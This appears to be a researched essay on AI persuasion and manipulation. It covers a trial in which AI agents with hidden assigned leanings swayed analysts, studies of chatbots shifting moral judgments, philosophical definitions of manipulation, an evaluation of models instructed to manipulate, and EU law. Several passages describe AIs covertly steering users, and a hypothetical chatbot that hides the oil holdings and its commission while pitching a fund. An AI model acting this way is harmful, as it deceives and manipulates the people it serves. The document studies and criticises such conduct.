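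When someone asks why you weighted farms equally, you naturally give a reason, and people don't usually add where they heard it. So the 15% doesn't prove that the analysts had forgotten the agent's part or wanted to hide it. But anyone who relies on such explanations to find out how much an AI shaped a report will learn very little. The analysts' confidence was no better guide to the agent's influence. Those who followed the agent on all four choices rated their confidence at 71 out of 100, and those who resisted at least once rated theirs at 73.

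### Was the work any better?

The assisted analyses seem to have been much better technically. Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI. Reviewers who didn't know who had used AI found serious errors in six of these 11 analyses, compared with three of the 50 assisted ones. The unassisted analysts took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the assisted analysts.

A gap of 55% to 6% is too large to plausibly be chance, even in groups this small. But the eleven chose their own group, and people who turn down an AI for a coding task may differ from those who accept one in skill, habits or how hard they meant to work. Only random assignment could show how much of the gap the agent caused.

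There is also evidence that delegating more work to an AI can make the results worse. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who took a company's data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often chose to leave the test unfinished so they could break the problem down and check the agent's work. An agent might well improve the average analysis while the people who check it least still end up with errors.

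### Too much influence, though no answer was wrong

Over-reliance usually means following wrong advice. That definition doesn't apply to the farming trial, because each option was defensible and nobody who followed the agent made a mistake. One could argue that there was no problem. If two methods are equally good, taking a colleague's suggestion or tossing a coin is a sensible way to save time.

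That defence works for a choice that doesn't matter, but these choices often decided whether the service survived. The outcome depended on a coin flip, which gave nobody a reason to choose either way. The test of independence from arbitrary influences can detect this problem, which measuring accuracy can't. At least 72 choices in every 100 would have come out differently if the coin had landed the other way. The considerations that should have settled some of them, such as whether the board cared more about small farms or total output, played no obvious part. A decision-aligned agent would have told the analyst that the weighting depended on the board's priorities and suggested asking the board.

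The board would also have misunderstood what it was getting, because it would have hired the expert partly for their judgment, and a signed report suggests that the expert used it. KIberblick notes that a signature is weaker evidence of independent judgment when an agent has shaped the work.

The effect could be larger across an organisation, because ordinary agents have leanings too. Without an assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten analysts working alone, each equally likely to pick either side of a choice, would all agree about once in 500 times. If they all used an agent with the same leaning and each followed it 86% of the time, they would all agree 22% of the time, and the board might take their agreement as a sign that the answer was sound. The 86% may be too high for everyday use, since the agent in the trial was told to argue for its side. IT之家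 reports that the researchers worry about this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety research.

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest remedies that all aim to help people notice a choice before it is made. Agents could give the strongest argument for every option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Users could state their assumptions, and organisations could decide which choices need a person's own judgment and set aside time for them. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests adding an instruction to the agent's configuration file that tells the agent to point out each such choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

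The trial didn't test any of these, but its results give some support to stating a view first. Among analysts who had done so, the agent's leaning changed the chance of keeping their option by about 53 percentage points, compared with 72 overall. That is still a lot of influence. Asking for the other side's best argument seems more promising, because the agent influenced analysts by presenting a good case for one option and rarely explaining why anyone would choose the other.

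### Weighing reasons or just deferring

Herdagdelen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the analysts had found the agent's arguments convincing or had simply gone along with them. The difference matters a good deal in moral questions. Someone who keeps a promise because an adviser showed her what it means to the other person has understood something she can use next time, unlike someone who keeps it only because the adviser told her to.

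Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate the two. They used everyday dilemmas between self-interest and concern for others. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do.

In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice for each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants thought it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read unselfish advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher made no detectable difference to this effect, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable. Participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared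 with 79 for the unselfish advice.

In the second experiment, 490 people could test a chatbot by asking it about problems of their own choosing. It gave some people sensible answers and others nonsense. For example, it told one person who asked about lazy teammates that interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant would help. The chatbot then gave everyone the advice from the first experiment on a dilemma they had already answered. People's answers changed by an average of 18.5 points, and those who had seen nonsense followed the advice about as much as those who had seen sensible answers.

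The third experiment casts doubt on the hopeful explanation that people ignore an adviser's record because they judge the reasons in each reply for themselves. The chatbot backed its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none at all. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, while absurd ones may have made the recommendation less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each reply as long as it seems good enough.

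Another possible explanation is that the reasons in these dilemmas are familiar to everyone. A person who reads only "keep your promise to your uncle" can easily supply the reason herself, and it may then change her mind. The experiment would be more informative with an unfamiliar dilemma, such as the weighting of farms, where most people couldn't supply the argument. Its result does fit with Park and colleagues' difficulty showing that value-matched reasons made an adviser more attractive when the recommendation stayed the same.

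### Do changes in moral judgment last?

A single piece of advice matters less if its effect wears off by the next morning. Two experiments from 2026 followed people for two weeks.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two GPT-4o chatbots, one that reasoned from moral rules (*deontology*) and one that reasoned from overall consequences (*utilitarianism*). The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

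The researchers needed to measure the two tendencies separately, since someone who refuses to harm one person to save five could be strongly attached to rules or merely unmoved by the numbers. Their method, *process dissociation*, compares dilemmas in which a harmful act does more good than bad with dilemmas in which it does more bad than good. If R₁ is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the first kind and R₂ the share in the second, then:

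utilitarian tendency U = R₂ − R₁

deontological tendency D = R₁ / (1 − U)

A person who rejects 90% of the acts that do more bad than good and 60% of those that do more good than bad scores 0.30 on U, her responsiveness to consequences, and 0.86 on D, her dislike of causing harm. If, after a conversation, she still rejects 90% of the first group but only 40% of the second, U rises to 0.50 and D falls only slightly, to 0.80.

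Each chatbot strengthened the tendency it argued from without changing the other. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological tendency and 0.98 in utilitarian tendency. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The deontological gap had shrunk by about 40%, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. People also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered and repeated their answers. Lyu and colleagues report that in a second experiment the shifts carried over to people's views on public policies, which memory of the dilemmas can't explain.

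Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report changes that didn't fade over two weeks. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a 9-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four others with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects. Where the persuasive chatbot argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the other four acts stayed about the same.

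The design makes these numbers hard to interpret. The chatbot argued for leniency whenever a rating was above 5 and for strictness whenever it was below, so it always pushed people towards the middle. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer again. The comparison acts averaged about 5.4, already near the middle, so they wouldn't have shown this drift. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but acts with equally extreme ratings would have made a more convincing comparison. The paper also describes the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the change between the later ratings was not statistically significant.

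Both studies measured judgments of particular cases. Neither showed that people changed which values they put first, for example from benevolence to achievement, so the phrase "moral values" in the title goes further than the evidence. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the change lasts. In the political experiments, more than half of the persuasive effect had faded after a month, and most of it within a year. One conversation can probably shift someone's moral judgments for a while, but the effect of talking to the same chatbot every day is quite uncertain.

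### When asking about values changes them

At its best, value matching means that a decision aid or chatbot finds out what a person cares about and then looks for the option that fits. This is difficult because people often don't work out what they care about until they have to choose, and the way someone asks them can affect what they decide.

In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better odds of being alive after five years, but carried a risk of dying during or soon after the operation. When the figures described how many people survived, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same figures described how many died. If a doctor had asked these people whether they cared more about living longer or avoiding an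 immediate risk, their honest answer might have depended on which version they had just read.

A change of this kind can help the person. The woman with the bad knee may first say she wants to avoid surgery at all costs. If her doctor then tells her how long recovery really takes, and she remembers that she had hoped to go walking with her grandchildren, she may decide she minds the operation less than she thought. The doctor has helped her by influencing her values, or at least how she describes them.

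Her answer changed for a different reason than the farm analysts' did. She would have wanted to know about the recovery whichever treatment the doctor preferred, whereas the analysts' answers depended on a coin flip. Lyu and colleagues also assigned people a chatbot by chance, and those people came away with different views about when it is right to cause harm. At least some of them probably had no settled answer for a neutral adviser to uncover.

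### Following, probing or presenting rival values

An AI meant to respect a person's values has to decide how much to question them. It could accept that the saver puts the environment first and recommend the green fund. This gives the AI the least opportunity to change her values, and it suits someone who has thought the matter through. For example, a vegetarian who asks for a recipe doesn't need to hear arguments for eating meat. But the saver stated her preference before she knew about the £70 a year, and she might drop it if the chatbot told her.

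The chatbot could probe for this by telling her about the fees and holdings, then asking whether keeping her money out of oil is worth £70 a year to her. The risk is that her answer may well depend on the wording, since "Would you give up £70 every year?" and "Is it worth £1.35 a week?" describe the same cost but could get different answers. Good decision aids deal with this by giving the figures in more than one form. A chatbot could do the same and tell her if her answers conflict, instead of picking the answer that suits its recommendation.

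The AI could also present rival values, making the best case for the green fund and then for the broad one. This is closest to what Herdagdelen and colleagues recommend, and it would have given the farm analysts the argument they rarely heard. It takes longer, though, and might unsettle someone who had good reasons for her view. The AI would still choose which values to mention and how well to argue for each, so it could favour one side while appearing balanced.

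Giving the facts and then probing is probably enough for a choice like the saver's. Rival cases seem worth the extra time when the decision is hard to undo, as with the knee operation, or when a person gives different answers to the same question. This advice is a judgment, because neither Anthropic's trial nor the experiments on moral advice compared these approaches.

Researchers could compare these approaches by repeating the coin-flip experiment. They would measure people's values a few weeks beforehand, randomly assign the AI a leaning, and have it follow those values, probe them or present rival ones. The best approach would bring the effect of the AI's leaning down from 72 points towards zero, while people with different priorities still made different choices. Both results matter because an AI that persuaded everyone to choose the green fund, whatever its assigned leaning, would also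 bring the effect to zero.

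## When does personalised persuasion become manipulation?

None of the analysts in Anthropic's farming trial guessed that their AI agent had hidden instructions about which side to take. Many people would say that the agent manipulated them. Others would point out that it told no lies, that every option was defensible, and that a colleague with strong opinions might have argued the same way. The two groups can agree on all the facts of the trial and still disagree, because they define manipulation differently.

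Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation differs from both coercion, which uses force or threats to leave someone with no reasonable alternative, and rational persuasion, which offers reasons that a person can weigh. They disagree about how to describe the kind of influence that lies between the two. Four of their accounts are especially useful for judging an AI because each gives an investigator something different to look for.

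### Influence that stays hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by thinking about what was affecting the decision. The weakness may be a bias that nearly everyone has or one person's particular fears, hopes or desires, which is why personal data matters so much on this account.

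The definition explains why people feel tricked when they discover that someone has manipulated them. Someone who argues with you or threatens you usually does it openly, so you know how they are trying to influence you.

But manipulation can be open too. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Nobody has hidden anything from her, but the adverts still seem manipulative.

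Susser and colleagues reply that in cases like this, the manipulator probably tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once people know about an influence, they can allow for it, as they do with many others. This is a good answer for a salesman whose flattery is too obvious to work, but it is less convincing for Zaire, because the adverts worked even though she understood them.

Klenk also objects that this account makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices. It implies that a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride hasn't manipulated him if the buyer sees through the appeal, even though the salesman would have done the same to a less alert customer. Governments that accepted this view might teach the public to be more careful when they should restrain the salesman.

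### Influence that causes a mistake

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026), has defended the idea that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters little to the decision. A chatbot could therefore manipulate the saver without telling her anything false, by keeping her mind on the £70 until she forgot to ask what the fund owned.

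Nagging is a problem for this account. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening for a month may wear a parent down without causing any false belief or unsuitable emotion. On Noggle's more recent *Mistake Account*, the parent still makes a mistake by acting against their own better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*. That answer works for a parent who regrets giving in. But another parent might sensibly decide that some peace is worth the price of a phone, and it is hard to say what that parent got wrong.

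In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) raises a different objection, that manipulators can prevent mistakes. For example, someone might manipulate a friend into giving up smoking. One answer, which Sunstein also considers, is that the mistake can lie in how a person reaches a decision. A smoker may be right to quit but wrong about the reason, because a friend has exaggerated the danger.

Supporters of this approach also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1996 paper, Noggle judged this by the manipulator's own standards, so a salesperson who sincerely believed a bad argument would not be manipulating anyone by repeating it. Others use an objective standard, which is easier to apply to a chatbot because researchers can check whether an argument is sound but can't easily establish what the chatbot believes.

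### Influence that doesn't respect reflection

Sunstein defines manipulation as trickery that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Suppose a doctor truthfully tells a patient that a drug will halve the risk of a stroke, but leaves out that the risk would fall only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, because the patient might not bother with the drug after hearing those figures. Sunstein counts this as mild manipulation. Since a guilt trip may involve no trick, Sunstein also offers a broader definition that covers any influence that fails to respect this capacity, even without trickery.

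An appeal can skip deliberation without being manipulative. Sunstein describes a girl who bursts into tears when her mother says she can't come to the school play. The girl isn't asking her mother to reflect, but if her tears are sincere, her mother learns how much the play matters, which a good decision should take into account. If the girl is faking, she is manipulating her mother.

The broader version of Sunstein's definition still includes too much. Someone who talks to adults as if they were children doesn't respect their capacity to reflect, but isn't necessarily manipulating them. Sunstein concedes this, and says that he means the definition to identify the cases that should concern law and policy, and that no single definition covers every case. That is a reasonable aim, but the definition then depends mostly on what "respect" means. Klenk complains that an earlier version of Sunstein's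 account already depended on an unstated view of which kinds of influence are appropriate.

### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk focuses on why the manipulator chose a particular method. On this account, you manipulate someone if you try to get them to do, think or feel something without caring whether your method shows them any reasons for it, even if you are sure that good reasons exist. A parent may have an excellent reason for wanting a small child to wear a coat, but use whatever method works, whether or not it shows the child that reason.

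Klenk considers persuasion manipulative if the persuader would have used the same method even if it gave people no reasons to act. For example, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent anything that made people open the app, but not if they chose the reminders to help users see why a pause might do them good. Klenk first called this carelessness, but now calls it the indifference view. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "carelessness" made people think of somebody lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care.

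The obvious objection is that this account counts nearly everyone as a manipulator. Few shops choose their background music to help customers see reasons, and people don't dress up for a first date to show what they are normally like. Klenk accepts that much buying and selling will count as manipulation, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This is consistent, but it means that calling a chatbot manipulative would no longer be a criticism, and somebody would still have to explain which manipulative chatbots are doing something wrong.

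The indifference view does have an advantage when applied to AI. Suppose a firm trains a chatbot only to sell more of the broad fund, and the chatbot learns to use the peatland argument because it works on people who care about nature. Nobody at the firm planned this, and the chatbot may not have intentions in the ordinary sense. Philosophers who think manipulation requires intent would have to say that no one has manipulated the saver, or that the chatbot has done so only in a looser sense. On the indifference view, this is manipulation because the training selected the argument for its effect on sales, regardless of whether it was a good one.

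Klenk goes further and suggests that machines may be unable to aim to reveal reasons to people, because most machines can't grasp cause and effect. This is less plausible now that chatbots can find flaws in a user's argument. It is now more useful to ask whether a chatbot's training rewards it for giving people good reasons or only for getting a result.

### Four chatbots for the saver

The saver who cares about the environment could meet any of these four chatbots:

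- **The honest search.** The chatbot tells her what both funds own and charge, asks whether avoiding oil companies is worth £70 a year to her, and recommends the green fund when she says yes.
- **The sincere explanation.** An operator with no stake runs the chatbot, which favours the broad fund because it is cheaper. It tells her about the oil companies and asks whether she would give the £70 to restore peatland. She would, and she agrees that this would do more for nature than avoiding the shares. The chatbot then explains the broad fund to her in those terms.
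- **The sales pitch.** The firm earns a commission on the broad fund. The saver would not give the £70 away, and would gladly pay it to avoid oil companies. The chatbot never asks. It says that the saving could restore peatland and doesn't mention the oil companies.
- **The disclosed sales pitch.** The chatbot makes the same pitch, but first tells her that the firm earns a commission if she buys the broad fund.

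The table applies each account to each chatbot. The verdicts are a reading of the definitions, since none of these philosophers discusses the saver.

| Chatbot | Hidden influence | Causes a mistake | Doesn't respect reflection | Indifferent to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest search | No | No | No | No |
| Sincere explanation | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Sales pitch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
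| Disclosed sales pitch | Arguable | Yes, if it still misleads her | Yes, but less so | Yes |

The accounts disagree about the disclosed pitch. If manipulation has to be hidden, the firm can say that it told the saver its motive, so she can allow for it. Susser and colleagues could answer that the method is still hidden, because she doesn't know that the chatbot picked the peatland argument to suit her or that it left out the oil companies. If manipulation means causing a mistake, whether the pitch is manipulative depends on whether the warning prevents one. It may not, since investors who knew a bank stood to gain from their choice followed its chatbot as much as others followed a neutral one. On the indifference view, disclosure doesn't matter, because the firm would still use the argument whether it was good or bad.

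Suppose the firm makes its undisclosed pitch to a different saver, who really would give the £70 to restore peatland and wouldn't mind owning oil shares. She buys the right fund for a sound reason, so it is hard to find a mistake, at least by an objective standard. Klenk would still call this manipulation, and both verdicts are partly right. This saver has no complaint about her fund, but the chatbot that gave her good advice would have given her bad advice just as readily. How it works is therefore a better guide to what will happen to the firm's next customer than her result is.

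The farming trial is a mixed case. The agent's leaning was hidden, but clear evidence could override it, so the agent wasn't wholly indifferent to reasons. It showed the analysts real reasons, though a coin flip determined which ones.

### Arguing from values you don't hold

The operator behind the sincere explanation may not care about peatland. People often argue from values they don't share, and doing so can be a form of respect, even if it can seem two-faced. Suppose a doctor with no religion has a Muslim patient whose diabetes makes it dangerous to fast during Ramadan. She could tell him only about his blood sugar, or she could also say that she doesn't share his faith but understands that it exempts people who are ill, and suggest that he ask his imam. The second approach takes seriously what matters to him, and he can judge that argument better than she can.

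The political philosopher John Rawls used the term *reasoning from conjecture* for arguing from another person's premises when the speaker doesn't share them. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he considered citizens whose religious or moral beliefs seem to conflict with democratic principles. Someone who doesn't hold those beliefs may try to show these citizens that their beliefs allow them to accept the principles after all. Rawls insists that the attempt must be sincere and not manipulative. The speaker has to explain openly what they are doing and say that they don't assert the premises themselves.

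The opposing case is strong. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers". To a manipulator, a bad reason is as good as a sound one if it works. The political theorist Keith Dowding would therefore bar persuaders in a democracy from appealing to reasons they don't accept themselves. AI makes this worry more pressing because it can argue from whichever value a listener holds, as GPT-4o did in the experiment on transgender rights.

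Sunstein recounts how, during the Second World War, a Lutheran pastor told Rawls and other troops that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese bullets. Rawls was furious because he assumed the pastor knew this was false. Sunstein thinks the pastor showed contempt for the soldiers by appealing insincerely to their faith to comfort them.

The doctor and the pastor both appeal to religious belief for someone else's good. But the doctor thinks her conclusion follows from her patient's beliefs and tells him where she stands, whereas the pastor, if Rawls was right, asserted something he didn't believe. Dowding's rule would forbid both appeals, which seems too strict. It would also be an odd rule for an AI, which may have no values of its own in the relevant sense. A more sensible rule would require whoever directs the AI to have good grounds for thinking that the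 listener's value supports the recommendation. The firm behind the sales pitch fails this test, because its chatbot never asked whether the saver would give the money away.

Openness also matters because it helps the listener know what to check. The sincere chatbot could say, "I favour this fund because it's cheaper. Since you care about nature, here is a reason that may matter more to you." The saver then knows that cost is the chatbot's main reason and that it is up to her whether the other reason counts. The admission might make the argument less persuasive, but if it does, some of the argument's appeal probably came from her belief that the chatbot cared about the same things.

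### Steering people towards better choices

Some hidden influence is meant to help, as when a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level in the hope that customers will eat better without noticing why. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias, but they say it might still be justified.

Defenders of such *nudges* point out that something has to go at eye level, just as a surgeon has to describe an operation somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded train. If he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door as it closes, he can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, every description favours one option a little, but that doesn't entitle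 the surgeon to exploit the effect. The surgeon can give both the survival rate and the death rate, as good decision aids do.

Explanations that are biased to help people can have benefits that only a very strict view of honesty would dismiss. Suppose an app correctly flags a mole as suspicious because its colour is uneven, but the user worries only about large moles and would probably ignore a warning about colour. The app therefore says that the mole's size is the main reason for concern. If 90% of the app's warnings are right and the adjusted explanations persuade ten more people to see a doctor, about nine of them will have needed to go and one will have made an unnecessary visit.

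But the false explanation also teaches the user to judge moles by size, so he may ignore a small mole with uneven colour next year. If the app has misread the colour, he can't correct it, because he doesn't know that colour was a factor. The app could usually tell him honestly where its criteria differ from his. A system that can disguise its reasons for a good purpose can also do so for a bad one if somebody changes its instructions.

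Even successful, well-meant manipulation may be partly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would say that Irving did the right thing overall but should have found an honest way to help. The philosopher Massimo Renzo's explanation is that Irving still imposes an aim on Tonya, even though the aim is her own success. Shlomo Cohen, by contrast, denies that manipulation is even typically bad, citing cases such as quietly easing someone's insecurities so that a conversation can go well. But Cohen uses the word "manipulation" much more broadly than most people do.

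Consent can remove much of the problem. A smoker might ask an app to nag him, or to use whatever argument will keep him from buying a packet. He then knows that the app will try to influence him, even if he doesn't recognise each attempt. Users of an app that adjusts its explanations could also agree to this in advance, and most participants who learned about such explanations wanted to know about them. Without consent, covert steering is easiest to defend in an emergency, when the harm is serious and there is no time to explain. The saver isn't in an emergency, so if the broad fund is better for her, the chatbot has time to explain why.

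### How researchers measure manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, breaks AI persuasion down into mechanisms, such as building rapport, personalisation and deception. It links each one to features of a model's behaviour, which gives developers something to count when they test a chatbot. The paper also separates two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong that manipulation does to a person's reasoning. *Outcome harm* is what follows if the manipulation succeeds and leaves the person worse off. If a saver sees through a manipulative sales pitch, it does process harm but no outcome harm.

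The distinction lets developers look for manipulative behaviour before a model has hurt anyone. This would be especially useful if the amount of such behaviour predicted how much a model influences people, because transcripts are easier to check than human decisions.

Google DeepMind tested this on Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a riskier one with higher potential returns. They then learned more about the funds in one of three ways:

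- Some read a set of cards that favoured one of the funds.
- Some talked to the AI, which had a hidden goal of promoting one fund. It had instructions not to deceive them or make things up.
- Some talked to the AI when it had the same kind of goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants divided the money again. They could also stake a small real bonus on their chosen strategy and ask to speak to a financial adviser.

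The researchers used another language model to search the public policy conversations for eight tactics from El-Sayed and colleagues' work: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The model found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the AI instructed to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the AI given only the hidden goal.

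The large difference in tactics made little consistent difference to what people believed or did:

| Subject | AI told to manipulate, compared with AI given only a goal |
|---|---|
| Public policy | No significant difference on any measure |
| Finance | Strengthened more people's existing leanings, but didn't change more people's minds or lead more of them to stake their bonus |
| Health | Changed more people's minds, but led to no significant difference in actions |

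Sabour and colleagues found that giving a chatbot a list of manipulative tactics hardly increased the number of people it steered to harmful options.

One reason may be that the two AIs behaved more alike than their instructions suggest. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If tactics turned up at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations with the AI that had only a goal would contain at least one, compared with about 84% for the AI told to manipulate. The experiment therefore compared two levels of manipulation. Both AIs also gave people many ordinary arguments, which may account for most of the persuasion. In finance, both influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures. But the study had no AI without a hidden goal, so it can't show how much of that influence was manipulative.

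People were less likely to adopt the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned others. Appeals to guilt or fear may therefore backfire. But these correlations were exploratory and don't show that the appeals put people off, because an AI may resort to frightening people when its other arguments are failing.

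The results also varied by country and subject. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US. In health, the AI given only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. A developer who tested a model on British voters would therefore have learned little about how it might affect Indian patients.

The saver's chatbot reveals a bigger limitation. The peatland pitch doesn't use guilt, fear, false urgency or any of the other tactics on the list, so a count of tactics would give the sales pitch the same clean score as the honest search. The measure of influence wouldn't separate them either, because both could change her mind. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a 2019 reply to Susser and colleagues by Klenk and Hancock, argues that researchers need to test whether online manipulation actually reduces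 people's autonomy and shouldn't assume that it does. Each philosophical account suggests a way to begin:

| Account | What researchers could check |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Can savers say afterwards what the chatbot wanted and how it tried to get it? |
| Causing a mistake | Do they know less about the funds than before, or overlook what matters most to them? |
| Not respecting reflection | Can they give the best argument for the fund they turned down? |
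| Indifference to reasons | Does the chatbot's argument change when the commission moves to the other fund? |

The last of these needs no human participants. Researchers could put the saver's question to the chatbot many times, switching which fund pays the commission. If the chatbot recommends whichever fund pays it and gives an environmental reason each time, it is using her values to steer her towards that fund. The firm could run this test in an afternoon, but the saver can't because she has no control over the commission.

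## Which laws, company rules and design choices limit personalised persuasion, and do they work?

The saver can't find out whether her chatbot's recommendation depends on the commission. But a regulator could demand to see the firm's instructions to the chatbot, and the developer of the underlying model could train it to refuse instructions to base recommendations on commission. Existing laws and company rules provide for both kinds of measure. They work better against lies and severe harm than against a selective argument that costs each customer a little money.

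### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a short list of practices, including manipulation (Article 5(1)(a)) and the exploitation of vulnerable people (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks either one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't define manipulative techniques. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission understands the bans, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

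Suppose the saver lives in Dublin and gets the undisclosed sales pitch, in which the chatbot uses peatland to sell her the broad fund and leaves out the oil companies. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
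4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The firm meets the first condition by running the chatbot, and the pitch could well meet the second. The European Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include an AI that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data, to the point of causing significant harm. Manipulation counts even if nobody intended it, since a model can learn it from training data or from feedback that rewards it. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, as in Klenk's example of the baby adverts.

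The third condition is plausibly met too. The Commission says that to make an informed decision, people must know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI may affect their behaviour. The saver doesn't know what the broad fund owns or why she is hearing about peatland. Authorities would normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider the effect on one person when a message is closely tailored.

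The pitch almost certainly doesn't meet the fourth condition. The main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The broad fund saves her £70 a year, and losing the chance to keep her money out of oil companies doesn't fit easily into any of those categories.

If the firm instead used her values to sell her a green fund that she would otherwise have thought too expensive, she would lose £70 a year, and a million customers like her would lose £70 million a year between them. The Commission takes into account the number of people affected, but it also says that the effect on each individual must be material and significant. A firm could therefore probably take a small amount of money from each of many people without breaking this ban.

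Article 5(1)(b) applies when an AI exploits someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with significant harm. It doesn't require that the person's ability to make an informed decision be impaired. Belonging to a religious minority can count as such a vulnerability, so a chatbot that used a minority's faith to sell its members a ruinous investment might break the rule. Neither loneliness nor caring about nature counts, though exploiting loneliness could fall under Article 5(1)(a).

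The table applies the guidelines to several messages that draw on a person's values or situation. No court has ruled on these cases.

| Message | Likely result under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| A chatbot explains both funds, asks whether avoiding oil is worth £70 a year, and recommends the green fund | Outside: lawful persuasion |
| The peatland pitch | Outside: no significant harm |
| An environmental argument for a fraudulent fund that takes the saver's £10,000 | Article 5(1)(a) applies |
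| A pitch for a deceptive investment that exploits an older person's cognitive decline | Article 5(1)(b) applies |
| A companion chatbot that uses someone's hopes to make them dependent, with a likely risk of self-harm | Article 5(1)(a) applies |
| A therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help smokers quit | Outside: no significant harm |

Whether the EU's strictest rule on AI manipulation bans a practice depends mostly on the rule's harm condition. There is a good case for having this condition, because regulators would otherwise have to judge a huge number of adverts, and philosophers still disagree about where manipulation begins. But it also means that the rule protects people's health and savings much more than their ability to choose for their own reasons.

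The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force in July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, its new prohibition concerns AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so it doesn't fill this gap.

### Laws that don't require significant harm

EU consumer law fits the peatland pitch better. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities need only show that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made. They don't have to prove significant harm or that a particular customer changed her mind. The European Commission notes that, according to the Court of Justice, even accurate information can mislead people if a business presents it in a way that distorts their decision. A firm that hid both its commission and the oil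 companies would therefore have trouble defending itself by showing that the £70 was real.

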